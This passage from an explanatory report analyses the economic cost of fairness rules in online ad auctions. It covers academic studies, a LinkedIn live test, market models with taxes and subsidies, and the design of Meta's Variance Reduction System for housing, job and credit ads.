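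That ranking seems to contradict Baumann and colleagues' simulations, but Quaresmini and colleagues gave both groups the same distribution of click probabilities throughout theirs, so the situation that made statistical parity expensive never arose. This does not explain why equality of opportunity cost more than parity, since Baumann and colleagues found that all definitions cost the same when the groups were equally interested. The losses that Quaresmini and colleagues report also include the social cost, so they are not losses of revenue.

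### What the advertiser gives up

An advertiser can also pursue parity by changing its own bids. Nasr and Tschantz (2019), in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, calculated the best way to do this in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. One version of their rule never lets the number of men who see the ad differ from the number of women by more than a fixed amount. Another limits the ratio between the share of men's slots and the share of women's slots that the advertiser wins, like the four-fifths rule that US regulators apply to hiring.

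Suppose the advertiser values every slot at 20, while rivals bid 21 for women and 5 for men. One woman and then two men visit the page, and the numbers of women and men the advertiser wins may not differ by more than one. With no rule, the advertiser loses the woman and wins both men, for a profit of 15 on each, or 30 in total. If it obeys the rule but still bids 20 for everybody, it loses the woman, wins one man and must pass up the other, so its profit falls by 50% to 15. It does better to bid 22 for the woman. It then pays the rivals' bid of 21 and loses 1 on her, but it can win both men for a total profit of 29, about 3% less than with no rule.

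Nasr and Tschantz's optimal bid therefore has two parts, the value of the slot itself and the effect of winning it on the value of later slots. The second part can be negative. For example, an advertiser that expects the next two users to be men, and is allowed to win only one of them, should bid less for the first in the hope of a lower price.

Nasr and Tschantz tested the bidding strategy on bids they generated and on the same Yahoo bids that Celis and colleagues used. The advertiser lost more when the rule was stricter or when one sex was scarce. If rivals pay more for women and few women visit, rivals take most of them, and the advertiser then has to stop bidding for men as well to comply with the rule. Nasr and Tschantz call the cost manageable in the more realistic settings.

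In most cases, the platform's revenue did not fall. The largest drop was 0.7%, under the strictest ratio rule with one constrained advertiser in each auction. Revenue rose as more advertisers adopted the rule, because constrained advertisers tend to overbid. In this set-up, part of what parity costs the advertiser is therefore extra income for the platform. The simulation leaves out any response from the other advertisers, who always bid their true values.

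The largest estimates of the advertiser's cost come from real campaigns. In *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*, Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020) spent about $18,300 on Facebook ads inviting residents of Durham and Greensboro, North Carolina, to vote on how to spend part of their city's budget. They wanted the voters, not just the people who saw the ad, to match the population by race and age.

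Their first difficulty was reaching the right people. In Durham, they aimed one campaign at users whom Facebook associated with African American culture. Only 21% of the resulting voters were African American, compared with 37% of the population. A campaign aimed at the whole city produced more African American votes per dollar. When they instead uploaded names from the public voter register, 69% of the resulting voters were African American.

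The cost remained uneven even with accurate lists. In Greensboro, votes per dollar differed more than sixfold between the campaign for African American voters and the one for everybody else. A gap that large makes equal outcomes expensive. If a vote costs $5 in one group and $30 in another of the same size, splitting $60 evenly between them buys seven votes, six from the first group and one from the second. Getting equal numbers of votes costs $35 a pair, so $60 buys fewer than four.

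Gelauff and colleagues used the Greensboro data to simulate how the city should have divided its budget. They split the population into twelve groups by race, sex and age, and looked for the budget that would bring as many groups as possible up to a minimum level of representation. With four campaigns, a vote cost $22.47 when the minimum was half of a group's proportional share of the votes, and $34.02 when it was the full share. With two campaigns, the cost rose from $23.73 to $43.67. The same money therefore bought 34% fewer votes at the full share than at half with four campaigns, and 46% fewer with two. Even at the higher cost, only eleven of the twelve groups reached their full share with four campaigns, and nine with two.

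Running more campaigns allows finer control, but making each one smaller can raise costs. When Gelauff and colleagues divided one audience into four equal parts, each with a quarter of the original $100 daily budget, the average price of a click rose. They suggest that Facebook may deliberately charge more for narrow audiences to discourage discrimination, though they could not confirm it.

The simulation is a proof of concept. Gelauff and colleagues estimated the cost of a vote in each group from a limited number of survey responses. They do not report the cost without a minimum, so the increases of roughly 50% and 85% in the cost per vote cover only the move from loose to strict parity, and the full cost of fairness would be higher.

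### A live test at LinkedIn

LinkedIn sells recruiters a tool for searching its members, and the order of the results affects who gets contacted. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company reordered the results to make the top ones more representative.

The method starts from a target mix and a ranked list of candidates. If 32,000 men and 48,000 women qualify for a search, the target might be 40% men and 60% women. The software fills the places one by one. If either sex is about to fall below its share, it picks the best-scoring candidate of that sex. Otherwise it picks the best-scoring candidate from either sex that has not yet reached its maximum. In this example, the first five results always contain two men and three women, and the first ten contain four men and six women.

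LinkedIn tested the new ranking by showing it to some recruiters and the old one to others. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, and the company's business metrics showed no statistically significant change. LinkedIn then introduced the new ranking for all users of the tool worldwide.

The LinkedIn test is the strongest evidence that a large company can apply a representation rule with little loss, because it involved paying customers and a working product. It rules out a large loss but could have missed a small one. It is weak evidence about ad auctions, because nobody bids for a place in LinkedIn's results, so no retailer pushes up the price of showing a woman. The software can often swap two candidates with nearly the same score, and a recruiter who looks through dozens of profiles may barely notice the difference.

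### Why the figures differ

| Study | Evidence | Rule | Whose loss | Size of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celis and colleagues | Replayed bids | Every advertiser wins equally on two keywords | Platform's revenue | Under 5% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Simulation | Statistical parity for one ad | Platform's value | 4% where women rarely click |
| Quaresmini and colleagues | Simulation | Several, for one ad | Platform's value minus a social cost | At most a couple of percentage points |
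| Nasr and Tschantz | Replayed and invented bids | One advertiser keeps to a ratio | Platform's revenue | At most 0.7% |
| Gelauff and colleagues | Real campaigns, then simulation | Votes match the population | Advertiser's votes per dollar | 34% to 46%, from loose to strict parity |
| Geyik and colleagues | Live test | Representative search results | Company's business metrics | No significant change |

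Much of the variation in cost comes from what the rule is meant to equalise. Equalising impressions costs less than equalising votes, because groups can differ greatly in how often an impression turns into a vote. Among rules on who sees an ad, the cost depends on how far the audience would be from the target without the rule, which is why statistical parity could cost 400 times as much as predictive parity in the same simulated market.

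The cost depends as much on the gap between bids as on the rule. Baumann and colleagues found no cost when men and women were identical, and any average over real ads would mix such cases with ones where the two groups differ widely. The total cost also depends on the share of advertisers under the rule. Celis and colleagues constrained every advertiser, while Nasr and Tschantz mostly constrained one bidder in ten, so their revenue figures are estimates of different things.

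The studies also measure different losses. Celis and colleagues measure what advertisers pay, while Baumann and colleagues measure what advertisers offer for each click, which is usually more than they pay. Neither figure includes the loss to an employer that reaches fewer people or pays more for each of them, and a platform's loss can be small because advertisers bear the rest. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022) gives an example of a market where a parity rule leaves every buyer worse off.

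None of the estimates in the table accounts for how rival advertisers might respond to the rule. A retailer that starts losing female viewers to job ads might raise its bids, which would add to the platform's revenue. Revenue would fall if an employer whose ads become more expensive advertised elsewhere. Some models that include such responses predict that the platform gains overall.

### The missing figure

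No platform appears to have published how a fairness constraint on its ads affected its revenue. Meta has adjusted bids for housing, job and credit ads since 2023, so it has the data to measure this. Outsiders can measure only the effects on advertisers. Imana and colleagues found that Meta's bid-adjustment system reached fewer people and raised advertisers' costs.

Academic work on related systems has a similar gap. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviews methods for reducing bias in software that recommends content or products. Of the studies it covers, 54% measured only performance, 17% only fairness, and 29% both. Live tests and industry studies were the most likely to measure performance. Researchers need to measure both fairness and performance in the same test to know how much performance they lost for a given gain in fairness.

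Even a platform that wanted to publish the figure would have to design the test carefully. Applying the rule to a random half of users and comparing revenue would exaggerate the loss, because auto-bidding would tend to move an employer's budget towards the half where its ads were cheaper. That would lower revenue under the rule and raise it elsewhere. Employers couldn't shift their budgets this way if the rule covered everyone. Applying the rule to whole cities or regions would reduce the problem but take longer to give a clear answer. The test would also have to run long enough for advertisers to change their budgets, since a loss measured in the first week could grow or disappear once they do.

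## How the cost is divided among platform, advertisers and users

In the earlier auction between a job advertiser and a clothes retailer, showing the job ad to 50 men and 50 women lowers total value from 1,100 cents to 850. The prices the two advertisers pay for their impressions determine how this 250-cent loss is divided between them and the platform, but don't change its size.

The job advertiser bids 4 cents for any user, and the retailer bids 2 cents for a man and 7 for a woman. Suppose the platform sells each of the 200 slots in a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1 cent, the least it will accept. Without a fairness rule, the job advertiser wins the 100 slots shown to men at the retailer's bid of 2 cents, and the retailer wins the 100 shown to women at the job advertiser's bid of 4. The platform collects 600 cents. The job advertiser makes a profit of 200 cents (the value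 of its slots minus what it pays for them), and the retailer makes 300.

If the platform now imposes parity and the job advertiser does not bid for the 50 men it gives up, the retailer gets them at the reserve price. The table shows the change in each party's position, in cents.

| How the platform complies | Platform | Job advertiser | Retailer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job ad to half of each group, at 7 per woman | +100 | −250 | −100 | −250 |
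| Job ad to half of each group, at 4 per woman | −50 | −100 | −100 | −250 |
| Job ad to nobody | −400 | −200 | +400 | −200 |

The retailer loses 100 cents at either price. It gives up the 3 cents it was making on each of 50 women and gains 1 cent on each of 50 men, who are worth 2 cents each and cost 1 cent each.

The job advertiser loses 100 cents by giving up 50 men on whom it was making 2 cents each. If it pays its own bid of 4 cents for each woman, it breaks even on the women. If it pays the retailer's bid of 7 cents, it loses 3 cents on each of 50 women, or another 150 cents. An advertiser that buys parity for itself, as Nasr and Tschantz propose, is in much the same position.

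The platform earns 1 cent instead of 2 on each of the 50 men who now see a different advertiser's ad, so it loses 50 cents. It used to collect 4 cents from the retailer for each of the 50 women who now see the job ad. If the job advertiser also pays 4 cents per woman, the platform's overall loss stays at 50 cents. If the job advertiser pays 7 cents, the platform earns 150 cents more from the women and gains 100 cents overall.

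Dropping the job ad removes the retailer's only rival, so the retailer buys all 200 slots for 1 cent each, and the platform collects 200 cents instead of 600. Of the ways to comply, dropping the ad loses the least total value but by far the most platform revenue, because the job ad sets the price the retailer pays even when it loses an auction.

That suggests the platform could shift more of the cost to the retailer. If it raises the job ad's bid for women to 7 cents, it could count the raised bid in every auction for women, including those the retailer wins. The retailer would then pay 7 cents instead of 4 for each of the 50 women it keeps, which moves another 150 cents from the retailer to the platform. Even if the job advertiser paid only 4 cents per woman, the platform would end up 100 cents ahead and the retailer 250 cents behind.

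Users have no column in the table because total value includes only bids, and nobody bids on a user's behalf. When the job ad goes to half of each group, 50 women see a job they would otherwise have missed, and 50 men no longer see it. Showing the ad to nobody is the levelling down that Baumann and colleagues simulated.

The platform's gain of 100 in the first row can't last. At 7 cents per woman, the job advertiser makes 100 on men and loses 150 on women, so it would do better to stop advertising. The platform would then lose 400, as in the bottom row. Its result therefore depends as much on whether advertisers stay as on the price it sets.

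### Taxes and subsidies in a market with budgets

In *Parity in Markets*, Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier (2022), two of whom worked at Meta, study who gains and who loses once advertisers can change what they buy. They use a Fisher market, a standard model in which buyers with fixed budgets (here, advertisers) compete for a limited supply of items (here, users' ad slots). Each advertiser spends where it gets the most value per dollar and keeps whatever it can't spend at a profit. Prices settle where demand equals supply. The model leaves out individual auctions, but Peysakhovich and colleagues argue that the overall result is the same when a platform spreads each advertiser's budget over many auctions.

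To enforce parity, the platform adds a tax to an advertiser's price for the group it over-serves and subtracts an equal subsidy from its price for the other group. The tax is the Lagrange multiplier on that advertiser's parity constraint, so the tax and subsidy have the same effect as the penalty and bonus in the auction. When the groups are the same size, an advertiser that complies buys equal amounts from both. Its taxes and subsidies then cancel out, so the rule moves money only by changing market prices.

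In one of their examples, an employer and a retailer each have $1 to spend. The employer values all the men's slots at $2 and all the women's at $1, while the retailer values the men's at $1 and the women's at $2. Without a parity rule, the employer buys the men's slots for $1, the retailer buys the women's for $1, and each gets $2 of value. Parity requires the employer to buy half of each, and the retailer buys the rest. The price of all the men's slots falls to $0.67, and the price of all the women's rises to $1.33. A $0.67 tax on the men's slots and a matching subsidy on the women's would change the employer's prices to $1.33 and $0.67, which makes it willing to buy both.

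Each advertiser ends up with slots worth $1.50 instead of $2. The platform still collects $2, because both advertisers still spend their whole budgets. Advertisers therefore bear the entire cost, and the retailer, which is not subject to the rule, bears half of it.

The platform can set the taxes without knowing how much anyone values the slots. In the later version, *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies*, the platform starts with no taxes, measures how far each audience is from parity, raises the tax on the over-served group in proportion to the gap, and repeats. In simulated markets, the average outcome came close to meeting the rule within 50 rounds.

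Only differences between taxes matter, because giving the same subsidy to every advertiser on every slot would raise prices by exactly that amount and leave nobody better off. An advertised "discount" for job ads is therefore not very informative unless the platform also discloses how prices changed.

### When the employers leave

Another example from Peysakhovich and colleagues has two advertisers under the parity rule and two outside it, each with $1. Suppose they are a trucking firm, a nursery, a tool shop and a clothes shop. They value all the slots in each group as follows:

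| Advertiser | Men's slots | Women's slots | Under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking firm | $1.50 | $0.40 | Yes |
| Nursery | $0.40 | $1.50 | Yes |
| Tool shop | $5 | $2 | No |
| Clothes shop | $2 | $5 | No |

With no rule, each group's slots cost $1.50 in total. The tool shop spends its dollar on two thirds of the men's slots, and the clothes shop spends its dollar on two thirds of the women's. The trucking firm buys the remaining third of the men's slots for $0.50 and keeps the rest of its money. The nursery buys the remaining third of the women's slots.

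Under parity, the trucking firm and the nursery must each buy equally from both groups. All the men's and women's slots together are worth $1.90 to either employer, but they cost at least $2 because each shop is willing to spend its whole dollar on its favourite group. Neither employer therefore buys any slots. The shops buy them all at $1 per group instead of $1.50, and each gets $5 of value instead of $3.33.

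The platform and the job seekers bear the cost of the rule. The platform's revenue falls from $3 to $2, and the rule achieves parity only because nobody sees any job ads. The employers lose nothing, since they had been paying exactly what the slots were worth to them. The shops gain, although the rule was not written for them.

With a tax of $0.55 on men's slots and an equal subsidy on women's, the trucking firm faces a price of $1.55 for men's slots, which it values at $1.50, and $0.45 for women's slots, which it values at $0.40. Each slot costs $0.05 more than it is worth to the firm. A small enough tax and subsidy would lead it to buy only men's slots, and a large enough one would lead it to buy only women's.

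The employers' complete exit depends on the chosen numbers, since $1.90 is only just short of $2, but the sharp fall in job ads is less sensitive to them. If each employer valued its less-favoured group at $0.60 instead of $0.40, both would stay in the market, at a price of $1.05 per group, but job ads would fill only about 5% of each group's slots, compared with a third before the rule. The employers are the weakest bidders and have money to spare, so even a moderate fall in what their purchases are worth to them removes most of their demand.

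To check how common the problem is, Peysakhovich and colleagues also generated 100 random markets for each kind of rule, each with eight buyers and ten items, drawing every value uniformly between 0 and 1. Parity made some advertisers better off and others worse off, whether or not the rule applied to them. The under-served group's exposure to the constrained advertisers never fell. They explain that because all values came from the same distribution, almost every buyer spent its whole budget, so no buyer had a reason to leave.

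The random markets are probably too optimistic about job ads. In them no group of advertisers is systematically weaker than another, whereas Lambrecht and Tucker's careers ad was at a disadvantage in competing for women. On the other hand, an employer that gives Facebook a fixed daily budget and tells it to buy as many clicks as possible does spend all its money, at least until it looks at the results. Finding out which case is closer to the real market would take data from outside the model.

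### A floor instead of parity

Parity can also waste slots. In another example, an employer values men's and women's slots equally but can get only half of the women's. Parity therefore limits it to half of the men's, and the other half go to a retailer that has no use for them.

An exposure floor avoids this. It requires that the covered advertisers together get at least a set amount of the protected group's slots, and it doesn't limit how many other slots they buy. The platform enforces it with the same subsidy for every covered advertiser on every protected slot. Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that no change to who gets what under the floor can benefit an advertiser, the platform or the protected group without harming one of the others. Parity does not guarantee this. In the random markets, where the floor raised the covered advertisers' minimum share of the protected slots from under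 15% to 30%, it mostly moved value from the other advertisers to the covered ones, and only a relatively small fraction of the covered advertisers lost.

Some advertisers can lose even though they receive a subsidy. Suppose a hospital and a warehouse are hiring, and two shops compete with them for users. Each of the four has $1 to spend. The hospital values women's slots at $2 and men's at $1, the warehouse values them at $2 and $1.50, and each shop values them at $3 and $2. With no rule, the two employers get a sixth of the women's slots. The platform then requires that they get at least half.

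To meet the floor, the platform takes $0.25 off the employers' price for women's slots. The shops get fewer women's slots and turn to men's slots, which pushes the price of men's slots up from $1.33 to $1.50. The warehouse had been buying only men's slots and making a profit on them. At $1.50 they cost exactly what they are worth to it, so its total value falls from $1.12 to $1. The shops also lose, and the hospital gains nothing because it buys more women's slots but pays exactly what they are worth to it.

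Women see three times as many job ads, and the platform earns more. The example's figures imply that its revenue rises from $3.33 to about $3.60, even after it pays the subsidy, because the employers now spend money they had been keeping. So a fairness rule can benefit both the platform and the protected group while leaving some advertisers worse off and none better off.

### Advertisers who respond by spending more

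Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay reach a stronger conclusion in *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*. In their model, a platform never earns less by enforcing equal exposure than it would without the rule. The model has one employer, which values every user the same, and one retailer, which values women more than men. Each advertiser chooses how much to spend on men and on women, and its share of a group's impressions equals its share of the money spent on that group. Economists have used contests of this form since a 1980 essay on rent seeking.

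With no rule, each advertiser raises its spending on a group until another cent would buy less than a cent's worth of impressions. The employer's share of women then works out as

employer's value ÷ (employer's value + retailer's value of a woman)

and its share of men follows the same formula. Using the values from the auction (4 for the employer, 7 and 2 for the retailer), the job ad reaches 4/11 or 36% of women and 4/6 or 67% of men.

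Yuan and colleagues compare this with two policies. The first, equal treatment, forbids the employer to spend more per person on one group than on the other. Platforms have widely adopted it under regulatory pressure, according to INFORMS's *New Research Finds That an ‘Equal Treatment’ Approach to Economic Opportunity Advertising* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher. The second adds equal exposure, so the platform also raises the employer's budget for women until women and men see the job ad equally often. The paper's formulas give these results for 100 men and 100 women, with money in cents.

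| | No rule | Equal treatment | Equal treatment and equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who see the job ad | 36.4 | 35.9 | 47.1 |
| Men who see the job ad | 66.7 | 67.1 | 47.1 |
| Platform's revenue | 388 | 385 | 424 |
| Employer's profit | 231 | 232 | 177 |
| Retailer's profit | 306 | 309 | 252 |

Equal treatment backfires here because the employer had been spending slightly more on women (93 cents) than on men (89 cents) to keep up with the retailer. The rule makes it spend 90 cents on each, which widens the gap. The platform also loses a little revenue because the advertisers compete less where competition was strongest. This happens whenever the employer's value is above the square root of the product of the retailer's two values, about 3.7 here. An employer with a lower value would have spent more on men without the rule, and in that case the rule narrows the gap and raises revenue.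 The effects in the table are tiny, so the better reading is that equal treatment does little either way.

Equal exposure changes the retailer's incentives much more. The platform promises to top up the employer's spending on women until men and women see the job ad equally often. If the retailer spends more on women, the top-up grows and cancels the gain. The retailer's share of women therefore depends only on how much the two advertisers spend on men, and the retailer can win more women only by winning more men. It cuts its spending on women from 162 cents to 112 and raises its spending on men from 44 cents to 112.

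Total spending on women falls from 255 cents to 212, and total spending on men rises from 133 to 212. The platform's extra revenue comes from new competition over men, whom the retailer used to leave largely to the employer. INFORMS describes this as the end of a "market segmentation" that had let advertisers avoid each other. The 2021 version of *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* attributes the gain to higher spending by both advertisers, and the employer's spending also rises, from 181 cents to 199. The platform never has to pay the top-up, because the retailer spends equally on both groups and leaves no gap to close.

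For two groups of n people each, the platform's extra revenue compared with no rule is

n × E² × (W − M)² ÷ [(2E + W + M) × (E + W) × (E + M)]

where E is the employer's value, and W and M are the retailer's values for a woman and a man. This can't be negative, and it is zero only if the retailer values both sexes equally. The gain comes to 36 cents in the example.

The advertisers pay, each losing about 53 cents of profit. This is more than the platform gains, since the rule also lowers total value. Eleven more women and 20 fewer men see the job ad, and in this model the rule always reduces the total number of people who see it. The press release's subheading, "Everyone Benefits", is therefore wrong under the model. Turner (2026), in *Digital platforms benefit from enacting fair-advertising policies, says Harbert researcher*, more carefully writes that the rule may cost advertisers more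 and that its effect on users depends on whether the goal is to reach more people overall or more of one group.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model uses no data. Yuan told Turner that this is an advantage because it lets researchers study policies nobody has tried. It also means the result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, and it depends heavily on some of them.

The most important assumption is that the retailer understands the rule and foresees that spending more on women will enlarge the top-up. If it instead takes the top-up as given and otherwise behaves as before, the platform actually has to credit the employer with 222 cents of spending it never made. The job ad reaches two thirds of each group. The employer's profit rises from 231 cents to 356, the retailer's falls from 306 to 100, and the platform's revenue falls from 388 to 378. The retailer now bears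 more than the whole cost, and the platform loses revenue, whereas it gained when the retailer foresaw the effect on the top-up. With the other values unchanged, the platform would gain only if the retailer valued a woman at more than 8 cents.

A retailer is unlikely to have that foresight on Facebook. The platform's software sets the retailer's bids, and the retailer competes with so many others that its spending barely changes how much help any employer gets. Even a retailer that understood the rule would have little reason to spend less.

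The number of advertisers also matters in an ordinary auction. If a second retailer with the same bids joins the second-price example, the two retailers push the price of showing an ad to a woman up to 7 cents and to a man up to 2 before there is any rule, so the platform collects 900 cents. If a rule then sends the job ad to half of each group and the job advertiser pays 4 cents per woman, the platform loses 150. If the job advertiser pays 7, the platform breaks even, but the job advertiser would rather leave. The retailers already compete with each other, so the rule adds no competition, and dropping the job ad no longer costs the platform anything.

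Research on targeting supports this, because a rule that stops advertisers from dividing up users undoes some of what targeting does. According to *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026), most empirical studies find that richer targeting information raises ad prices and the publisher's revenue. Both fall where fine targeting leaves too few bidders for each user. The Yuan model has only one retailer, an extreme case of too few bidders, so it describes the situation most favourable to the platform. A local labour market or an unusual audience may also have few bidders, but women aged 25 to 44 in a large city probably don't, because many retailers want to reach them.

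Other designs reduce revenue even in simulation. In *Balancing Efficiency with Equality* (2024), revenue fell as the fairness requirement became stricter. With one group of 100 and another of 900, two fair auctions earned 13% and 39% less than the best auction without the requirement.

### Helping the weaker bidder

There is evidence from auctions outside advertising that an auctioneer can profit from favouring some bidders. A strong bidder with no serious rival pays little. Helping a weaker bidder compete forces the strong one to pay more, and the extra revenue can exceed what the auctioneer loses when the weaker bidder wins.

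Ayres and Cramton, in *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity*, studied an auction of paging licences in which the US Federal Communications Commission gave large bidding credits to businesses owned by women and minorities. They estimated that the credits raised the government's revenue by $45 million, because established firms bid more aggressively against the new competitors.

Mummalaneni (2026), in *Affirmative action as a cost cutting tool in procurement markets*, studied reverse auctions, in which Virginia's state agencies normally bought goods such as canned food and office paper from the lowest bidder. In 2006 and 2007, agencies could choose a vendor from a preferred group even if someone else was cheaper, and they did so in 19% of auctions. Mummalaneni used the bids to estimate each vendor's costs and simulated how vendors would bid if agencies favoured the preferred group more strongly.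 In the simulation, the large, cheap vendors cut their prices, and the state saved money overall. The savings were over four times larger when agencies varied the size of the preference from auction to auction than under the best fixed preference.

The savings depended on the preferred vendors being weaker bidders. In 2006, the preferred group included small, women-owned and minority-owned firms, and its costs were much higher than its rivals'. The savings were much smaller in 2007, when the group included only small firms. Job advertisers are plausibly the weaker bidders when competing to reach women, since retailers outbid them, but they are often the stronger bidders for men.

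Parity differs from these programmes in a way that works against the platform. A government that wants to save money can stop where more help would start to cost it, but a platform under a parity rule has to keep going until the audiences match. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025), an empirical study of ad auctions, shows how far the most profitable amount of help can be from the amount parity requires. The policy that earned the most revenue earned much of it by lifting a new advertiser into second place, which raised the price for the winner without changing who won. The effect was largest in markets with few bidders.

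In the original auction example, with one retailer, a platform could raise the job ad's bid for women from 4 cents to 6.9. The retailer would still win the auction for every woman and would pay 290 cents more in total. The platform could truthfully report that it had increased job advertisers' bids for women by more than 70%, even though no more women would have seen the job ad.

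## How Meta's Variance Reduction System works

Raising an ad's bid changes its audience only if the new bid wins. When Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), it had to decide how much to raise bids, and for which users. Meta launched VRS for US housing ads in January 2023 and for US job and credit ads in October 2023, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) by Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), written by the engineers who built the system, explains how it works.

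### What the settlement required

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act through both its targeting options and its delivery algorithm. The Justice Department sued in June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. Meta denied any wrongdoing.

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) gave Meta until the end of 2022 to stop offering housing advertisers Special Ad Audience, a tool that found users who resembled their existing customers. It also required Meta to build a system to bring the audience of housing ads closer to the eligible audience by sex and estimated race, but did not specify how close. If the two sides could not agree on targets, the settlement would lapse and they would return to litigation.

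Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets in January 2023, and the agreement extended court oversight to June 2026. The department's letter to the judge, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), gives the targets as coverage figures, the share of housing ads whose delivery variance is at most 10% or 5%. The table shows Meta's later results and the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which the letter describes as the vast majority of housing ads.

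| Trait and variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, January–April 2024 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

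The final targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions are slightly lower, with 90.2% of ads required to be within the 10% limit for sex and 80.1% for race. Smaller ads have no target. Even at the final stage, about one in twelve large ads may exceed the limit for sex and about one in five for race, by any amount.

### How Meta measures variance

For each ad, Meta compares two ratios. The eligible ratio is a group's share of the ads that eligible users have seen recently, and the delivery ratio is its share of this ad's impressions:

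eligible ratio = impressions of any ad shown to the group's eligible members ÷ impressions of any ad shown to all eligible users

delivery ratio = this ad's impressions shown to the group ÷ all of this ad's impressions

variance = half the sum, over all groups, of |delivery ratio − eligible ratio|

Under the settlement, a user is eligible if they fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. The eligible ratio covers the same 30 days, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones.

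Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible for a landlord's ad. The men see an average of 60 ads a month and the women 40, so the eligible ratio is 60% men to 40% women, even though the groups are the same size. If 750 of the ad's 1,000 impressions go to men, the delivery ratio is 75% to 25%. Each group's share differs by 15 percentage points between the two ratios, and the variance is half the sum of those differences, or 15%. Moving 150 impressions from men to women would make the delivery ratio match the eligible ratio, and moving 50 would bring the variance down to the 10% limit.

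For race, Meta uses four groups: white, Black, Hispanic and other. Variance is measured in percentage points of the whole audience, so it can be low even when a small group receives far less than its share. For example, if Black users have an eligible ratio of 13% but receive only 3% of the impressions, and white users receive the other 10 percentage points, the variance is 10%. The ad is within the limit, although Black users received less than a quarter of the impressions that parity requires.

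The measure is a form of statistical parity. Timmaraju and colleagues suggest that it can also count as equality of opportunity if everyone who fits the targeting is treated as qualified to see the ad. But this assumption would make the two definitions the same, and it ignores any difference between groups in how many people want an advertised flat. The system takes the advertiser's targeting as given, so a landlord who advertises only in a mostly white area can have a mostly white audience and a variance of zero.

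### Estimating race and protecting privacy

Most users tell Meta their sex, but Meta does not record their race. It estimates race from surname and postcode (in the US, ZIP code) with a common method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which relies on census data. For each race, the method multiplies two numbers:

chance of a race ∝ share of people with this surname who are of that race × share of all people of that race who live in this area

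Suppose 60% of the people with a user's surname are white and 40% are Black, and the user's area is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white people and 3 in 10,000 of its Black people. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 60 for white and 120 for Black, so the probability that the user is Black is 120 out of 180, or 67%. In its compliance figures, Meta assigns a user to a race if the probability is above 50%, and leaves out users for whom no race passes 50%.

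Meta makes these estimates for batches of impressions and keeps only the totals for each ad. It also adds a random number to each total, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out one person's race from a change in the totals. One version draws the random number from a normal distribution with

standard deviation = √(2 × ln(1.25 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. With ε at 0.5 and δ at 0.00001, for example, the standard deviation is about 10 impressions. That is a tenth of a batch of 100 impressions. After 100 such batches, the random numbers have partly cancelled out, and the error is only about 1% of the running total. The measurements are therefore least reliable for small ads and at the start of a campaign.

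### Deciding whose impressions to favour

When a housing ad enters an auction, software called a controller decides whether to raise its bid for that user. The controller has two inputs. The first is a user embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes from the user's activity to predict clicks on ads. Meta keeps data on sex and race, and anything derived from it, out of that model. The second input is the sign of the ad's latest variance for each group, which indicates whether women, for instance, are currently seeing the ad too little or too much.

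Meta trains the controller in a simulation that replays logged auctions and raises bids at random. After each batch of impressions, the controller receives a reward equal to the number of impressions that went to under-served groups minus the number that went to over-served groups. If women are under-served and a batch of 100 impressions goes to 60 women and 40 men, the reward is 20. The controller has no data on which of the 100 users were women, so it has to give each user a score such that the scores in the batch add up to the reward.

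Over many batches, the best-fitting scores are close to +1 for users who are almost certainly women and close to −1 for users who are almost certainly men. In an auction, the controller raises the bid if the user's score is positive. Meta never gives the system anybody's sex, but the system in effect learns to guess it from behaviour, which it must do to shift an ad's audience.

The controller receives only the sign of the variance, so it corrects just as strongly when women are 1 percentage point short as when they are 30 points short. If it overshoots, the sign flips at the next measurement and it corrects in the other direction. Timmaraju and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. But they note that the controller's choices do not affect which users come next, so it can take the best action each time without planning ahead.

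Meta trains separate controllers for sex and race. Each votes to raise or lower the bid, and the bid changes only if they agree. Suppose an ad is reaching too few women and too few Black users. If the controllers predict correctly, both vote to raise the bid for a Black woman, but their votes split for a white woman or a Black man. Meta also tried giving more weight to the trait with the larger variance, but equal votes worked better.

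### Setting the size of the change

Once the controllers have voted, the system multiplies the advertiser's part of the total bid:

total bid = advertiser bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

The advertiser bid is what the impression is worth to the advertiser, and the quality bid is Meta's adjustment for the user's experience. In the first auction example, an employer's ad had an advertiser bid of 2 cents and a quality bid of 0.5 cents, and it lost a slot shown to a woman to a clothes retailer whose total bid was 3.5 cents. To tie, the employer's advertiser bid would need a multiplier of (3.5 − 0.5) ÷ 2, or 1.5.

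Meta calculates the multiplier needed to win each of many past auctions and takes the 40th percentile, which would have been enough in about 40% of them. If the multipliers needed in five past auctions were 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 2.5 and 6, a multiplier of 1.3 would have won two of the five. With that multiplier, the employer's ad would rise to 3.1 cents and still lose to the retailer.

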